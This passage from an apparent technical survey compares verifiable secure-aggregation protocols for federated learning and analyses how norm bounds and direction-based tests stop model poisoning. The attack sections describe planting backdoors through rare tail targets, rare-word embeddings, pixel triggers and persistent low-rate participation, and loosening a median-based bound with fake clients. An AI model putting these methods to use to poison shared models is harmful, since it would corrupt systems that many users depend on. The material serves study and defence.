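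A malicious decryptor could also report an honest client. Armadillo settles these disputes without another round of questions, because the server can check each complaint itself. Clients encrypt the shares with RSA, a public-key system in which anyone can repeat the encryption, and a decryptor that complains about a share has to reveal it. Suppose that encrypting a share means cubing it modulo 33, and that client C sent the share 4, which the server saw as the ciphertext 31. If the decryptor reveals 4, the server encrypts it, gets 31, and knows that this is the share the decryptor received. It can then compare the 4 with C's commitment. If the decryptor claims to have received 7, the server gets 13, which doesn't match the ciphertext, and ignores the complaint.

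In the third round, malicious decryptors can still send false sums, which the server removes with error correction, as in EIFFeL. This works only if enough decryptors are honest. Ma and colleagues use 512 decryptors for a key of 256 numbers. By their formula, if 10% of the decryptors drop out, about 13% can be malicious.

| System | Rounds, as Ma and colleagues count them | Response to a failed norm proof | Response to a wrong mask or share |
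|---|---|---|---|
| RoFL | 6 | Can exclude the client | Aborts |
| ACORN-detect (corrected) | 7 | Aborts | Aborts |
| ACORN-robust | 6 plus a number that grows with log n | Excludes the client | Excludes the client |
| EIFFeL | 4 | Excludes the client | Excludes the client |
| Armadillo | 3 | Excludes the client | Excludes the client |

Armadillo loses some of ACORN's bandwidth savings. In Ma and colleagues' description, clients don't pack their entries, so each 16-bit entry becomes a 253-bit ciphertext. An update with about a million entries therefore takes 33 MB, as much as the separate commitments that ACORN avoids. A smaller modulus would shorten the ciphertexts but require additional range proofs from the clients.

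### A server that accuses honest clients

ACORN-robust and Armadillo protect privacy only if the server is semi-honest. When ACORN-robust excludes a client, the server collects all of that client's masks and can read its update. This doesn't matter much if the client cheated, but a malicious server could falsely accuse an honest client to see its data. Ma and colleagues suggest that the server could be required to prove each accusation, though this would require more communication.

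Armadillo's server normally doesn't receive any individual client's key, even if that client cheated. But in the third round, the decryptors exclude whichever clients the server names, so a malicious server could name everyone except one client and get that client's key from the decryptors' sums. Requiring evidence for each exclusion would help here too, as would requiring a minimum number of remaining clients.

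Bell and colleagues claim more for ACORN-detect. They say it remains private even if the server is malicious, and refer to a formal proof in the full version of their paper. Ma and colleagues dispute that such a proof can work for ACORN-detect or RoFL. The usual argument uses a simulator that has to produce fake masked vectors before it is known which clients the server will count. The simulator later changes the masks so that the total comes out right. It can't do this if clients have to commit to their masks and prove statements about them. Ma and colleagues think that commitments with special properties could solve this problem. They object to the proof, but don't describe an attack that would reveal a client's update.

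## What do the checks cost as models grow?

In RoFL, EIFFeL, ACORN and Armadillo, a client computes on every entry of its update, so doubling the number of model parameters roughly doubles the time a check takes. The systems differ more in how much data they send and how they handle more clients. The table gives figures from the four design papers, with an asterisk on those that were calculated or extrapolated rather than measured.

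| System | Entries per update | Client time | Client data | Server time | Rounds | Largest update tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoFL | 262,144 | 154 s (L∞), 157 s (L2) | 51 MB (L∞), 75 MB (L2) | 19–20 s per client | 6 | 818,000 |
| EIFFeL, 100 clients | 1,000 | 1.3 s | 13.3 MB | About 1 s | 4 | 10,000 |
| EIFFeL, 100 clients | 10,000 | 11 s | 132 MB | About 10 s* | 4 | 10,000 |
| ACORN-detect, 500 clients | 262,144 | 76 s | 0.84 MB | 143 s for all clients | 7 | 1,048,576 (clients), 262,144 (server) |
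| ACORN-robust, 1,000 clients | 262,144 | No benchmark | 1.35 MB* | No benchmark | 6 plus a number that grows with log n | None |
| Armadillo | 16,384 | About 17 s | At least 0.5 MB* | One batched check of all proofs | 3 | About 1 million |

The rows aren't strictly comparable. Lycklama and colleagues timed RoFL on a cloud machine with 16 virtual processors, while Bell and colleagues ran ACORN in a single thread on a laptop. The proofs also differ. ACORN's clients prove that 16-bit entries are in range, EIFFeL's prove the result of a circuit with about four gates per entry, and Armadillo's prove both an L∞ and an L2 bound. EIFFeL's figures allow for 10 malicious clients out of 100 and a server that may attack the clients' privacy, whereas Armadillo's server is only semi-honest.

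Phones are slower than any of these machines. A Pixel 6 Pro took about three times as long as the laptop to do an ACORN client's work, so an update with 262,144 entries would take the phone nearly four minutes per round.

### Where the time and data go

A RoFL client sends 192 bytes for each entry of its update, 64 for the commitment and 128 for the proof that the commitment's two halves match. For 262,144 entries, this accounts for 50 MB of the measured 51 MB, whereas the unprotected update would take about 1 MB. An L2 bound adds about 96 bytes per entry for the commitment to the square and its proof. Lycklama and colleagues compare the upload to a few minutes of compressed HD video and consider it manageable, but clients must repeat it every round. In one of their tests, 48 clients trained an image classifier with 273,000 parameters for 160 rounds and sent 411 GB in total.

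Checking only a random sample of entries skips most of the range proofs. This cuts the client's time from 154 to 9 seconds and the server's time per client from 19 to 3 seconds, but it saves almost no data.

ACORN-detect's clients pack ten 16-bit entries into each 32-byte number, so 262,144 entries take up 839 KB. The commitments and proofs add about 2 KB. With 1,000 clients and a looser bound, each entry's total across clients needs more bits, and the upload comes to about 1 MB. For a million entries, generating the proof takes 285 of the client's 296 seconds.

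ACORN's server also saves a lot of work by verifying the clients' proofs together. Most of the computation in verifying a Bulletproof involves public bases that are the same for every client, so the server gives each client's check a random weight, adds the checks together and does this part once. Verifying 500 proofs for 262,144 entries took 131 seconds, or about a quarter of a second per client, compared with 19 to 20 seconds for RoFL. From 524,288 entries upwards, verification ran out of memory on the 16 GB laptop, though the server could process the proofs in smaller batches.

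Ma and colleagues use the same method in Armadillo. If a batch fails, the server splits it into smaller groups until it finds the false proofs. To find one false proof among 500, it would halve the group about nine times, and each check repeats the work that batching is meant to do only once. A few malicious clients could therefore make verification several times slower.

The server can spend more time on other work than on verifying proofs. With 10,000 clients, a million zeros and ones per client, and 5% of clients dropping out, ACORN's server took 919 seconds. Verifying the proofs took 133 seconds, and regenerating masks took most of the rest. Bell and colleagues also tested a lattice-based encryption scheme in place of ordinary masks. With 10% of clients dropping out and no input checks, this cut the time to recover and remove the masks from 1,650 seconds to 10.

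However, each client also has to prove that the encryption's random errors are small. For 65,536 entries of 16 bits, this raised proof generation time from 19 to 26 seconds. Armadillo's clients also need a second range proof for the errors, the same length as the one for the update. This may partly explain why an Armadillo client needs about 17 seconds for 16,384 entries while an ACORN-detect client needs only 4.4, though the hardware and software differ too.

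Ma and colleagues argue that the number of rounds matters more than such differences, and report that Armadillo computes a sum up to seven times faster than ACORN-robust. The comparison is partly an estimate. Bell and colleagues never implemented ACORN-robust, so Ma and colleagues counted its operations and timed those. ACORN-robust's communication also rises sharply with the shares of clients that may be malicious or drop out. Bell and colleagues put it at 1.35 MB per client when both shares are 5% and 14 MB when both are 33%.

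### Doubling the clients in EIFFeL

When more clients join, each client's work hardly changes in RoFL and ACORN but grows in EIFFeL, where every client verifies every other client. Verification in EIFFeL also gets harder as the number of malicious clients grows.

With 100 clients, 10 of them malicious, each client checks shares from 99 others. The shares lie on polynomials with 11 coefficients, so each check involves 11 public numbers. For an update with 1,000 entries, this makes

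99 × 11 × 1,000 ≈ 1.1 million

terms to compute. With 200 clients, 20 of them malicious, there are 199 other clients and 21 coefficients, which gives about 4.2 million terms. Doubling the number of clients nearly quadruples the work.

The measured times grow somewhat more slowly, because other parts of the protocol don't increase as fast. Roy Chowdhury and colleagues report 1.1 seconds per round for 50 clients, 2.4 for 100 and 7.0 for 200. The first doubling multiplied the time by about 2.2 and the second by about 3, so the factor is approaching four. Time and data grow roughly in proportion to the length of the update. With 100 clients, going from 1,000 to 10,000 entries raised the time per round from 2.4 to 20.5 seconds and the data per client from 13.3 to 132 MB.

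Bell and colleagues extrapolate that with 1,000 clients and 262,144 entries, each EIFFeL client would handle 240 GB per round. They start from 94 MB for 100 clients and 10,000 entries rather than 132 MB, probably because they assume 5% malicious clients instead of 10%. Either way, EIFFeL is impractical at this scale. Roy Chowdhury and colleagues suggest that each client could interact with only a few others, as in newer secure aggregation protocols. The overhead would then grow only slightly faster than the number of clients.

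EIFFeL's published figures are probably also too low for a secure deployment. The benchmarks use a 56-bit prime for the shares, and the check strings need a group whose exponents wrap around at the same prime. An attacker can compute a discrete logarithm in a group that small in about 2²⁸ steps, which takes a computer minutes at most. Using numbers of about 250 bits, as RoFL and ACORN do, would make every share more than four times as long.

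### How much accuracy do smaller updates lose?

In RoFL's tests, rounding entries to 8 bits lowered the accuracy of two image classifiers by one percentage point each and had no measurable effect on a digit recogniser or a text generator.

To send fewer numbers, RoFL's clients can train a short vector that determines the whole model, and EIFFeL's clients project their updates to a shorter length.

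| System and task | Parameters | Numbers per update | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoFL, digits | 19,000 | 5,000 | 99% to 97% |
| RoFL, small image classifier | 62,000 | 12,000 | 60% to 58% |
| RoFL, larger image classifier | 273,000 | 40,000 | 85% to 82% |
| EIFFeL, digits | 60,000 | 1,000 | Little change |
| EIFFeL, larger image classifier | 273,000 | 10,000 | About 7% lower |

For the larger image classifier, RoFL's method shortened a round with an L2 bound from an extrapolated 2,250 seconds to 208, but reduced accuracy by three percentage points. EIFFeL compresses the same network four times as much and loses more accuracy, although Roy Chowdhury and colleagues measured this loss while the model was under attack, so the two figures aren't exactly comparable. EIFFeL's result for digits may reflect how easy that task is more than the effect of projection. ACORN avoids these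 losses because its clients can send every entry, but they need time to prove statements about all of them.

### How large a model is within reach?

The largest model in RoFL's and ACORN's training tests is a text generator with 818,000 parameters. For this model, ACORN-detect with an L∞ bound raised a client's time per round from 285 to 510 seconds, a factor of 1.8. For an image classifier with 62,000 parameters, it raised the time from 0.9 to 18 seconds, a factor of 21. The factor is higher for the small model because its clients had very little training to do, so it depends as much on the training task as on the proof.

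Ma and colleagues (2025) designed Armadillo for small models, with up to about a million parameters, on phones and similar devices. They exclude large language models because they consider training them by federated learning impractical in the first place. The proofs would also be an obstacle. If ACORN's client computation and upload size keep growing in proportion to the update's length, a laptop would need more than three days per round for an update with a billion entries. The upload would be about 3.2 GB, compared with 2 GB for the bare 16-bit entries, so computation would be a much bigger problem than bandwidth.

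Other proof systems could shift this balance, but they have drawbacks. For an update of 8,192 entries with RoFL's commitments, Groth16 cut the server's check from 0.57 seconds with Bulletproofs to 0.01, but raised the client's time from 5.5 seconds to 610. Bell and colleagues expect some newer systems to be faster for clients, and mention lattice-based proofs as a candidate, but they didn't test any. RiseFL's random norm test avoids most of the range proofs, but its clients still have to commit to every entry.

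Training fewer parameters may be more promising. A low-rank adapter leaves a language model's original parameters unchanged and learns a small correction to some of its weight matrices. The correction to a matrix W is the product of two thin matrices, B·A. If W is 4,096 × 4,096, it contains 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 8, B is 4,096 × 8 and A is 8 × 4,096, so together they contain 65,536 numbers.

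These dimensions are common in language models with about seven billion parameters. Adapting two matrices in each of 32 layers takes 64 × 65,536, or about 4.2 million, numbers. This is four times as many as in ACORN's largest client benchmark, so a proof should take a laptop about 20 minutes and the upload should be about 14 MB. With a rank of 2, the adapter would have 1,048,576 numbers, exactly the size of that benchmark, and the proof would take about five minutes. These estimates are extrapolations. Bell and colleagues' training tests cover only image classifiers and the small text generator, as do those of Lycklama and colleagues.

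The proof would probably take a smaller share of the client's time than these numbers suggest, because each training step still has to run through the whole language model. But few phones could train such a model, so the clients would more likely be organisations such as hospitals, where Shejwalkar and colleagues think model poisoning is unlikely.

Adapters also complicate the norm bound. The bound is meant to limit the change to W, but the client commits to B and A. If each is a single number, increasing B by 1 changes their product by 1 when A is 1 and by 100 when A is 100. Averaging causes a similar problem. If one client has B = 1 and A = 3 and another has B = 3 and A = 1, both products are 3, but the server averages B and A separately and gets 2 × 2 = 4.

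Both problems disappear if A is public and fixed, so that clients train only B. This also halves the length of the update. If the rows of A have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, a change to B has the same L2 norm as the change it causes in W. RoFL's random matrix P preserves lengths in the same way, so existing L2 proofs would work unchanged for such an adapter. Fixing A makes training less flexible, as RoFL's short vectors do, and the loss of accuracy would depend on the task.

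## Which poisoning attacks does a norm bound stop?

A norm bound limits how far an attacker can push the model in one round. If every update must satisfy an L2 bound of B, k malicious clients among m do best to send updates of length B that all point in the same direction. This pushes the model by

kB/m per round.

A norm bound slows an attacker down but doesn't exclude one. Lycklama and colleagues trained a digit recogniser with 30 clients per round and a bound that never rose above 0.86, so a single attacker could move the model by at most 0.86/30, or about 0.029, per round. Over 75 rounds, these moves could add up to 2.15. That is almost four times the length of a typical honest update, which was about 0.57 when the bound was 0.86.

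If the server adds only part of the average to the model, the limit on how far one attacker can move the model shrinks in proportion. In the same researchers' image task, the server selected 40 clients per round and applied 40% of their average. Their highest norm bound for that task was 2.81, so one attacker could move the model by at most 0.4 × 2.81/40, or about 0.028, per round, and by up to about 14 over 500 rounds.

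These figures are upper limits, because honest clients' training reverses some of the attacker's changes. They also measure only how far the model moves. Whether a shift of 2.15 is enough to plant a backdoor depends on which inputs the attacker targets.

### Attacks on common inputs

Experiments published by Lycklama and colleagues in 2023 cover two kinds of target in two tasks. A **prototypical target** is a kind of input that is common in honest clients' data, such as an ordinary handwritten seven. A **tail target** is rare in that data, such as a seven with a bar through it when other people's sevens have none.

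| | Digits (Federated-MNIST) | Images (CIFAR-10) |
|---|---|---|
| Clients | 3,383 | 100 |
| Clients per round | 30 | 40 |
| Model parameters | 44,426 | About 273,000 |
| Accuracy before the attack | 88% | 80% |
| Prototypical target | Sevens by 30 of the writers, to be read as ones | Green cars, to be labelled birds |
| Tail target | Sevens with a bar, to be read as ones | Southwest Airlines planes, to be labelled trucks |

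The attacker knows the bound and trains on a mixture of ordinary and mislabelled examples. The researchers tried three ways of fitting the resulting update to the bound. With projected gradient descent, the attacker shrinks the update repeatedly during training, so that training can adapt to the limit. The second method, Neurotoxin, also avoids the 5% of parameters that changed most in the previous round, since honest clients will probably change them again and overwrite the backdoor. The third, Anticipate, simulates several future rounds of honest training to find an update whose backdoor will survive them.

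Without a norm bound, one client could plant a backdoor in a single round by multiplying its update by 30 in the digit task or by 100 in the image task. Bounds of 4 for the digit task and 5 for the image task stopped this attack with all three methods.

A more persistent attacker controlled one client that took part in every round. Without a bound, the attacker kept backdoor accuracy (the share of target inputs given the attacker's label) above 95% for digits and above 80% for images. Bounds of 1 and 5 prevented the prototypical backdoors with hardly any loss of accuracy on other inputs.

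The protection weakened as the attacker gained more clients. With 2 malicious clients out of 30 in each round, backdoor accuracy for digits stayed close to zero, but with 8 it exceeded 50%. In the image task, 2 malicious clients out of 40 had little effect, while 20 raised backdoor accuracy above 50%. By the formula above, 8 attackers out of 30 can move the model by 27% of the bound in every round. They then no longer need oversized updates, so no bound that honest updates satisfy can stop them.

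A norm bound also removes most of the advantage that model poisoning, in which the attacker crafts an update directly, has over data poisoning. Lycklama and colleagues found that, with a bound in place, data poisoning reached at least 60% of the backdoor accuracy of model poisoning for the same number of malicious clients. The bound prevents the scaling that makes model poisoning powerful, so it weakens model poisoning much more than data poisoning, which is easier to carry out.

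### Why rare inputs are harder to protect

The norm bound also stopped single-round attacks on tail targets. But an attacker who took part in every round could plant these backdoors slowly, reaching 50% backdoor accuracy after 75 rounds for digits and 500 rounds for images. Under the same bound, backdoor accuracy for the prototypical targets stayed below 10% throughout training.

The difference comes from the honest clients' data. Many of them have ordinary sevens with correct labels, so their updates correct the model whenever it starts to classify sevens as ones. Almost none have sevens with a bar, so their updates do little to correct errors on those. In tests where the attacker planted a backdoor in a single round, honest training removed the prototypical backdoor within a few rounds, while the tail backdoor in the digit recogniser lasted at least 200 rounds.

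Suppose, as a simple model, that the attacker pushes the digit recogniser by 0.029 in each round, and honest training then undoes a fixed share of the total push so far. If honest training undoes half of it each round, the total never exceeds 0.058. If it undoes only 1%, the total reaches about 1.5 after 75 rounds and keeps growing towards 2.9.

Experiments in *Attack of the Tails* support this explanation. The researchers gave some honest clients correctly labelled examples of the attacker's rare targets. In all five tasks, the attack became less effective as honest clients held more of these examples, but it was still fairly strong when they held half of them.

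Rare targets can also require a smaller change to the model. Suppose a model computes a score w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ for an input (x₁, x₂), and all honest clients' inputs are (1, 0). The attacker wants to raise the score of a target input by 1 without changing the scores of the honest inputs, so it can change only w₂. If the target is (0, 1), raising w₂ by 1 is enough. If the target is (1, 0.1), which closely resembles the honest inputs, w₂ has to rise by 10. At 0.029 per round, the first change takes at least 35 rounds and the second nearly 350.

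*Attack of the Tails* proves a more general version of this for a layer of a neural network. The closer a target is to an honest input, the larger the change to the layer's weights must be. There is also an upper limit, which depends on adversarial examples, inputs that someone has altered slightly so that the model mislabels them. If altering each of n target inputs by at most ε is enough to fool the model, an attacker can plant a backdoor by changing the layer's weights by at most

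ε·√n/σ,

where σ is small if some of the inputs look nearly alike to that layer. Instead of altering the input, the attacker alters the weights so that the layer responds to the original input as it would have to the altered one. The proof requires the layer to have at least as many units as there are honest and target inputs together, which real training sets usually far exceed. It makes small backdoor updates plausible, but doesn't show how small they are for a realistic model.

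Lycklama and colleagues trace the problem to memorisation, drawing on Vitaly Feldman's argument that models have to memorise rare examples to reach high accuracy. In collections of photographs or texts, many kinds of input appear only a few times each, but together they make up a significant share of the data. In federated learning, all the examples of one kind may be on a single phone. If only one person in a round writes sevens with a bar, the model has to learn from that person's update that a barred seven is a seven. An attacker who labels barred sevens as ones can send an update of the same length, and the model learns the wrong label in the same way. A bound tight enough to prevent this would also keep the model from learning unusual handwriting from honest clients.

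The researchers also had the attacker assign a label to images of random noise, which no honest client has. Despite the norm bound, the model learned this label almost perfectly in fewer than 100 rounds.

An attacker can turn common inputs into rare ones by adding a small pattern of pixels. Doing this to the prototypical targets raised backdoor accuracy by more than 85 percentage points for digits and 25 for images. It helps only an attacker who can add the same pattern to inputs once the model is in use.

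In text models, a rare word can serve as the trigger. These models store a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each word in their vocabulary, and a client that never uses a word has little reason to change its embedding. *Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning by Rare Embeddings and Gradient Ensembling* (2022) describes an attack that hides the backdoor in the embeddings of rare words. A norm bound of 0.5 didn't reduce accuracy on clean text. It disrupted the backdoor slightly during training, but the final backdoor accuracy was nearly the same as without a bound. Tighter bounds weakened the backdoor more but also made the model worse at its main task.

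### Choosing the bound

For digits, Lycklama and colleagues found that a norm bound of 10 was too loose to stop a persistent attacker and that 0.1 slowed training unnecessarily. For images, a bound of 30 was too loose and 1 was too tight.

The right bound depends on the model, the data and the training settings. A bound of 1 stopped the prototypical backdoor for digits with almost no downside, but slowed the image classifier's training. Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019) used the same collection of handwritten digits in *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?*, and a bound of 3 stopped their attack. Their clients' learning rate was ten times as high as in Lycklama and colleagues' experiments, which probably made honest updates longer. About nine in ten honest updates had a length below 2.

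Results for fixed bounds are hard to compare unless researchers also report the norms of the honest updates. *DOPA* (2025), for example, tests its single-client backdoor attack against bounds of 1.0 and 0.1, but whether these are strict or lenient depends on the honest updates in that experiment. For the same reason, the numbers from RoFL's small networks can't be applied directly to a language model's adapter with millions of parameters.

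Honest updates also become shorter as training progresses. A bound that fits the first rounds will later be too loose, just when honest clients' updates are too small to counteract an attacker. RoFL's server therefore sets each round's bound to 1.5 times the median length that clients report. The resulting bounds ranged from 0.24 to 0.86 in the digit tests and from 1.96 to 2.81 in the image tests. These bounds stopped the prototypical backdoors without slowing training.

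The median protects the bound only if most reporting clients are honest. Suppose five honest clients report lengths of 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7. The median is 0.5, so the bound, set at 1.5 times the median, is 0.75. If four malicious clients join and each report 100, the median rises to 0.7 and the bound to 1.05. With six malicious clients, the median is 100 and the bound is 150, which is too loose to give any protection.

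Deshmukh (2024) proposes in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* that a single attacker could exploit this by registering many fake clients that report inflated lengths, which would loosen RoFL's bound. Deshmukh didn't test the attack, and expects the model's performance to suffer noticeably before the attacker has enough fake clients to control the median. An attacker with a majority of clients also has little need for a looser bound, because its updates can already outweigh the honest ones in the average. The server still has to limit how many identities one person can register, since neither the median nor the proofs can do this.

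An L∞ bound can also stop prototypical backdoors. In Lycklama and colleagues' tests, limits of 0.01 per entry for digits and 0.05 for images stopped them without reducing accuracy. But an attacker who sets all 273,000 entries of an image update to 0.05 produces an update with an L2 norm of about 26, five times the L2 bound that worked for the same model. The projected gradient attack in those tests couldn't use this larger norm to insert a backdoor, though an attack designed for L∞ bounds might do better.

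### The dispute over norm bounds

Researchers initially disagreed about whether norm bounds stop backdoors. In 2018, Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested their attack on a word-prediction model whose server clipped updates to a length of 15 and added random noise. The backdoor still worked if the attacker controlled at least 50 of the 1,000 clients in a single round. Clipping and noise strong enough to stop it also greatly reduced the model's accuracy on ordinary text.

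Sun and colleagues were more optimistic about norm bounds. They trained a digit recogniser with 30 clients per round, one of them malicious. The attacker tried to make the model read certain writers' sevens as ones. Unlike earlier researchers, they let honest clients have correctly labelled examples of those sevens. A bound of 3 stopped the attack with almost no effect on accuracy, but a bound of 5 did not stop it. With 30 clients, these bounds let the attacker move the model by at most 0.1 and 0.17 per round, a fairly small difference.

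"Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?" concluded only that norm clipping considerably limits the backdoor attacks known at the time, and suggested that an attacker who could take part in several rounds might find a better strategy. It also noted that range proofs could enforce a bound under secure aggregation, but that nobody yet knew how to do this efficiently.

*Attack of the Tails: Yes, You Really Can Backdoor Federated Learning* responded to Sun and colleagues' paper less than a year later. Its attackers chose rare targets, such as Southwest Airlines planes for an image classifier or positive tweets about the film director Yorgos Lanthimos for a sentiment classifier. In tests on these two tasks, with one attack every ten rounds, the attacker planted the backdoor using updates fitted to the norm bound. Data poisoning also worked against norm clipping, probably because the attacker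 could add a little of the backdoor each time.

*Attack of the Tails* showed that norm bounds can't stop every backdoor. This doesn't contradict Sun and colleagues' results, because they targeted inputs that honest clients also had, while the later paper used inputs that only the attacker had. Lycklama and colleagues tested both kinds under the same conditions and reproduced both outcomes, which is the strongest evidence that the choice of target explains most of the disagreement.

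Results for text are less clear. *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (2020) reports that a bound of 10 reduced backdoor accuracy on CIFAR-10 images from 90% to 26% without affecting the main task. On three backdoors in a model trained on Reddit comments, the same bound left backdoor accuracy at 60% to 70%. For tweets, a bound of 15 left it at 43%. Backdoors may survive more easily in text because it contains many rare words and phrases, but the bounds may also have been looser relative to the honest updates.

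Shejwalkar and colleagues studied only untargeted attacks, which are meant to lower the model's accuracy on all inputs. Their attacker trains the model to make more mistakes and then scales the update to fit the bound. Even when 1% of clients were malicious, robust ways of combining updates kept the loss of accuracy below one percentage point in most settings. Norm bounding was as effective as much more complicated methods.

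They also call plain averaging without a bound highly robust, but their figures don't fully support this. When 0.01% of clients used model poisoning, accuracy fell from 83.4% to 73.4% on handwritten characters and from 85.4% to 76.4% on shopping records. Most operators would consider a loss of nine or ten points serious, so these results are a good argument for using a norm bound.

Lycklama and colleagues confirmed that norm bounds work better against untargeted attacks than against backdoors. Untargeted attacks became effective only when the bound was about 30 times the median length of an update, while backdoor attacks already had significant success at 15 times the median. This is probably because an untargeted attack makes the model worse on every honest client's data, so all their updates help to reverse it.

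### How often can an attacker take part?

Backdoors on rare inputs succeed under a norm bound only if the attacker can contribute in many rounds. Lycklama and colleagues' persistent attacker had a client in every round, which is hard when the server picks clients at random from a large population.

Suppose a share p of all clients is malicious. A round with m clients then includes pm malicious ones on average, and each can push the model by B/m. Multiplying the two gives an average push of at most

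pB per round.

The number of clients per round doesn't affect the result, because a server that selects more clients picks malicious ones more often but gives each proportionally less influence. Shejwalkar and colleagues also found that the number of clients per round didn't affect robustness. The table shows how long an attacker would need to push the digit recogniser by 2.15 if the bound were always 0.86 and honest clients reversed none of the push.

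| Share of clients that are malicious | Average push per round | Rounds needed |
|---|---|---|
| 3.3% (one in every round of 30) | 0.029 | 75 |
| 1% | 0.0086 | 250 |
| 0.1% | 0.00086 | 2,500 |
| 0.01% | 0.000086 | 25,000 |

Shejwalkar and colleagues consider 0.1% of clients a realistic maximum for data poisoning and 0.01% for model poisoning, which requires the attacker to break into each device. They estimate that a phone costs about $25, not counting the work of gaining full control of it. For an app with a billion installations, buying enough phones to make up 0.01% of clients would mean 100,000 phones, or $2.5 million, and 1% would cost $250 million. An attacker could take over existing phones instead, but would have to evade detection and keep the malicious software compatible with the app. Anyone able to do that could make more money by stealing passwords or committing bank fraud. An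 insider at the app's developer could reach far more phones, but would probably also control the server, in which case no check on clients would help.

A norm bound helps most against attackers who control few devices. Suppose 1,000 of 10 million phones are malicious and the server selects 100 phones per round. Over 500 rounds, the server has a more than 99% chance of selecting at least one malicious phone, but it selects only about five on average. If the server uses plain averaging without a bound, one selection can be enough for the attacker to replace the whole model. A norm bound prevents this because each malicious update can then shift the average by at most a hundredth of the bound.

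*Attack of the Tails* tested attack frequencies from every round to once in 100 rounds, and also tested groups of attackers that made up 0.5% to 5% of all clients. Less frequent attacks planted the backdoor more slowly but still succeeded if training continued for long enough. However, even 0.5% is five times Shejwalkar and colleagues' limit for data poisoning and 50 times their limit for model poisoning.

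Honest training also matters more when attacks are rare. If honest training undoes 1% of the attacker's push each round and 0.01% of clients are malicious, the accumulated push averages less than 0.01 and never reaches 2.15. Waiting helps the attacker only if honest clients reverse almost none of the push, which may be true for a word that none of them use.

In a small federation, an attacker can easily influence every round. If 20 hospitals train a model together and all take part each time, one malicious hospital has 5% of the influence in each round. Fenaux and colleagues' backdoors needed only this share, and no usable norm bound stopped them. Lycklama and colleagues' attacks on prototypical targets failed with the same share of malicious clients, so the outcome also depends on the attack and the target.

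Shejwalkar and colleagues found data poisoning completely ineffective in such federations, but that result covers only untargeted attacks. Lycklama and colleagues found that, under a norm bound, data poisoning achieved at least half the backdoor accuracy of model poisoning on tail targets. A hospital employee could therefore plant a backdoor by repeatedly mislabelling one rare type of scan, without altering the training software, and every update would satisfy the norm bound.

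## How often do richer tests pass a poisoned update?

A norm bound does not depend on an update's direction. Roy Chowdhury and colleagues also ran EIFFeL with three tests that consider direction, called norm ball, Zeno++ and cosine similarity. Each compares the client's update u with a public reference vector.

### Comparing an update with a reference

In norm ball and Zeno++, the reference is an update v that the server computes from a clean public dataset. The server also uses this dataset to set the thresholds for all the tests. In the experiments, the dataset was 10,000 random examples from the same collection as the clients' data. MNIST has 60,000 images of handwritten digits, so this left 50,000 for 5,000 clients, or 10 each. The server had 1,000 times as much data as each client, and its data matched the clients' better than most real servers could expect.

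Norm ball accepts an update that is close enough to v:

‖u − v‖₂ ≤ ρ.

This is the distance test from the earlier circuit example, which accepted the honest update (3, −4) and rejected its reversal. The idea comes from a filter in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (2017) that removes training examples too far from their class average. The radius ρ has to be fairly small, because a ball whose radius exceeds the length of v also contains updates that point the wrong way. If ρ is 1.5 times the length of v, an attacker can submit −0.5v and pass.

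Zeno++ estimates whether an update would reduce the model's error on the public data. Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2019), in *Zeno++*, rescale u to the length of v and accept it if

γ⟨v, u⟩ − ρ‖u‖² ≥ −γε.

The first term approximates how much the error would fall if the server took a step of size γ in the client's proposed direction. The second term penalises large steps, and ε sets how far the result may fall below zero. Roy Chowdhury and colleagues print ‖u‖ without the square, which changes how strict the test is for different lengths of v. In either version, u and v must both be gradients or both be parameter changes, because a gradient points towards higher error and training moves the parameters the other way.

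Since u and v have the same length after rescaling, the test depends only on the angle between them. Their cosine similarity, cos(u, v) = ⟨u, v⟩/(‖u‖·‖v‖), is 1 if they point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. Dividing the original formula by γ‖v‖² gives

cos(u, v) ≥ ρ/γ − ε/‖v‖².

Xie and colleagues set γ to 0.1, ρ to 0.002 and ε to 0.1. If v has length 5, an update passes when its cosine with v is at least 0.016, so almost any angle below 90 degrees is enough. If v is shorter than about 0.31, the required cosine falls below −1 and every update passes, but rescaling also makes the updates too short to do much damage in one round.

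The third test sets a threshold for the cosine similarity directly. EIFFeL's version compares u with u′, the change that the server made to the global model in the previous round, and should accept u if

cos(u, u′) ≥ ρ.

Roy Chowdhury and colleagues print "<" instead, as do Choi, Rachuri and colleagues (2025) in *SLVR*. Taken literally, that test would reject updates that agree with the model's recent progress and accept the same updates reversed. Both papers attribute the test to *FLTrust* (Cao, Fang and colleagues, 2020), where an update is trusted more if its direction is closer to the reference. So the "<" is probably a mistake, or the authors meant cosine distance, which gets smaller as two vectors become more similar.

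A circuit with a positive threshold ρ can avoid division and square roots by checking that ⟨u, u′⟩ is positive and that ⟨u, u′⟩² is at least ρ²‖u‖²‖u′‖².

### Seven attacks on EIFFeL

Roy Chowdhury and colleagues tested the four predicates, including the plain norm bound, with 100 clients per round. Five of the clients were malicious in the backdoor attacks and ten in the other attacks.

| Attack | What the malicious clients send |
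|---|---|
| Sign flip | An honest update with its signs reversed, multiplied by a constant |
| Scaling | An honest update multiplied by a constant |
| Additive noise | An honest update plus random noise |
| Min-Max | A harmful update no farther from any honest one than two honest ones can be from each other |
| Min-Sum | The same idea, using the sum of the distances to all honest updates |
| Backdoor 1 | An update that teaches the model to read sevens as ones |
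| Backdoor 2 | An update that teaches the model to label green cars as birds |

The researchers compared the accuracy of EIFFeL's models with a baseline in which the server applied the same test to unprotected updates.

| Dataset | Model parameters | Entries after projection | Accuracy relative to the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 60,000 | 1,000 | Comparable |
| EMNIST (digits from 3,383 writers) | 60,000 | 1,000 | Comparable |
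| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 70,000 | 5,000 | Comparable |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 273,000 | 10,000 | About 7% lower |

The experiment mainly examined whether random projection weakens the tests, and it mostly doesn't. If two vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.8, projecting them to 1,000 entries typically changes that similarity by only about 0.01. But a test that misses an attack on full updates will usually miss it on projected ones too, so comparing the two results wouldn't reveal the failure. The abstract's stronger claim is that the model reached the same accuracy on MNIST with 10% poisoned updates as with none.

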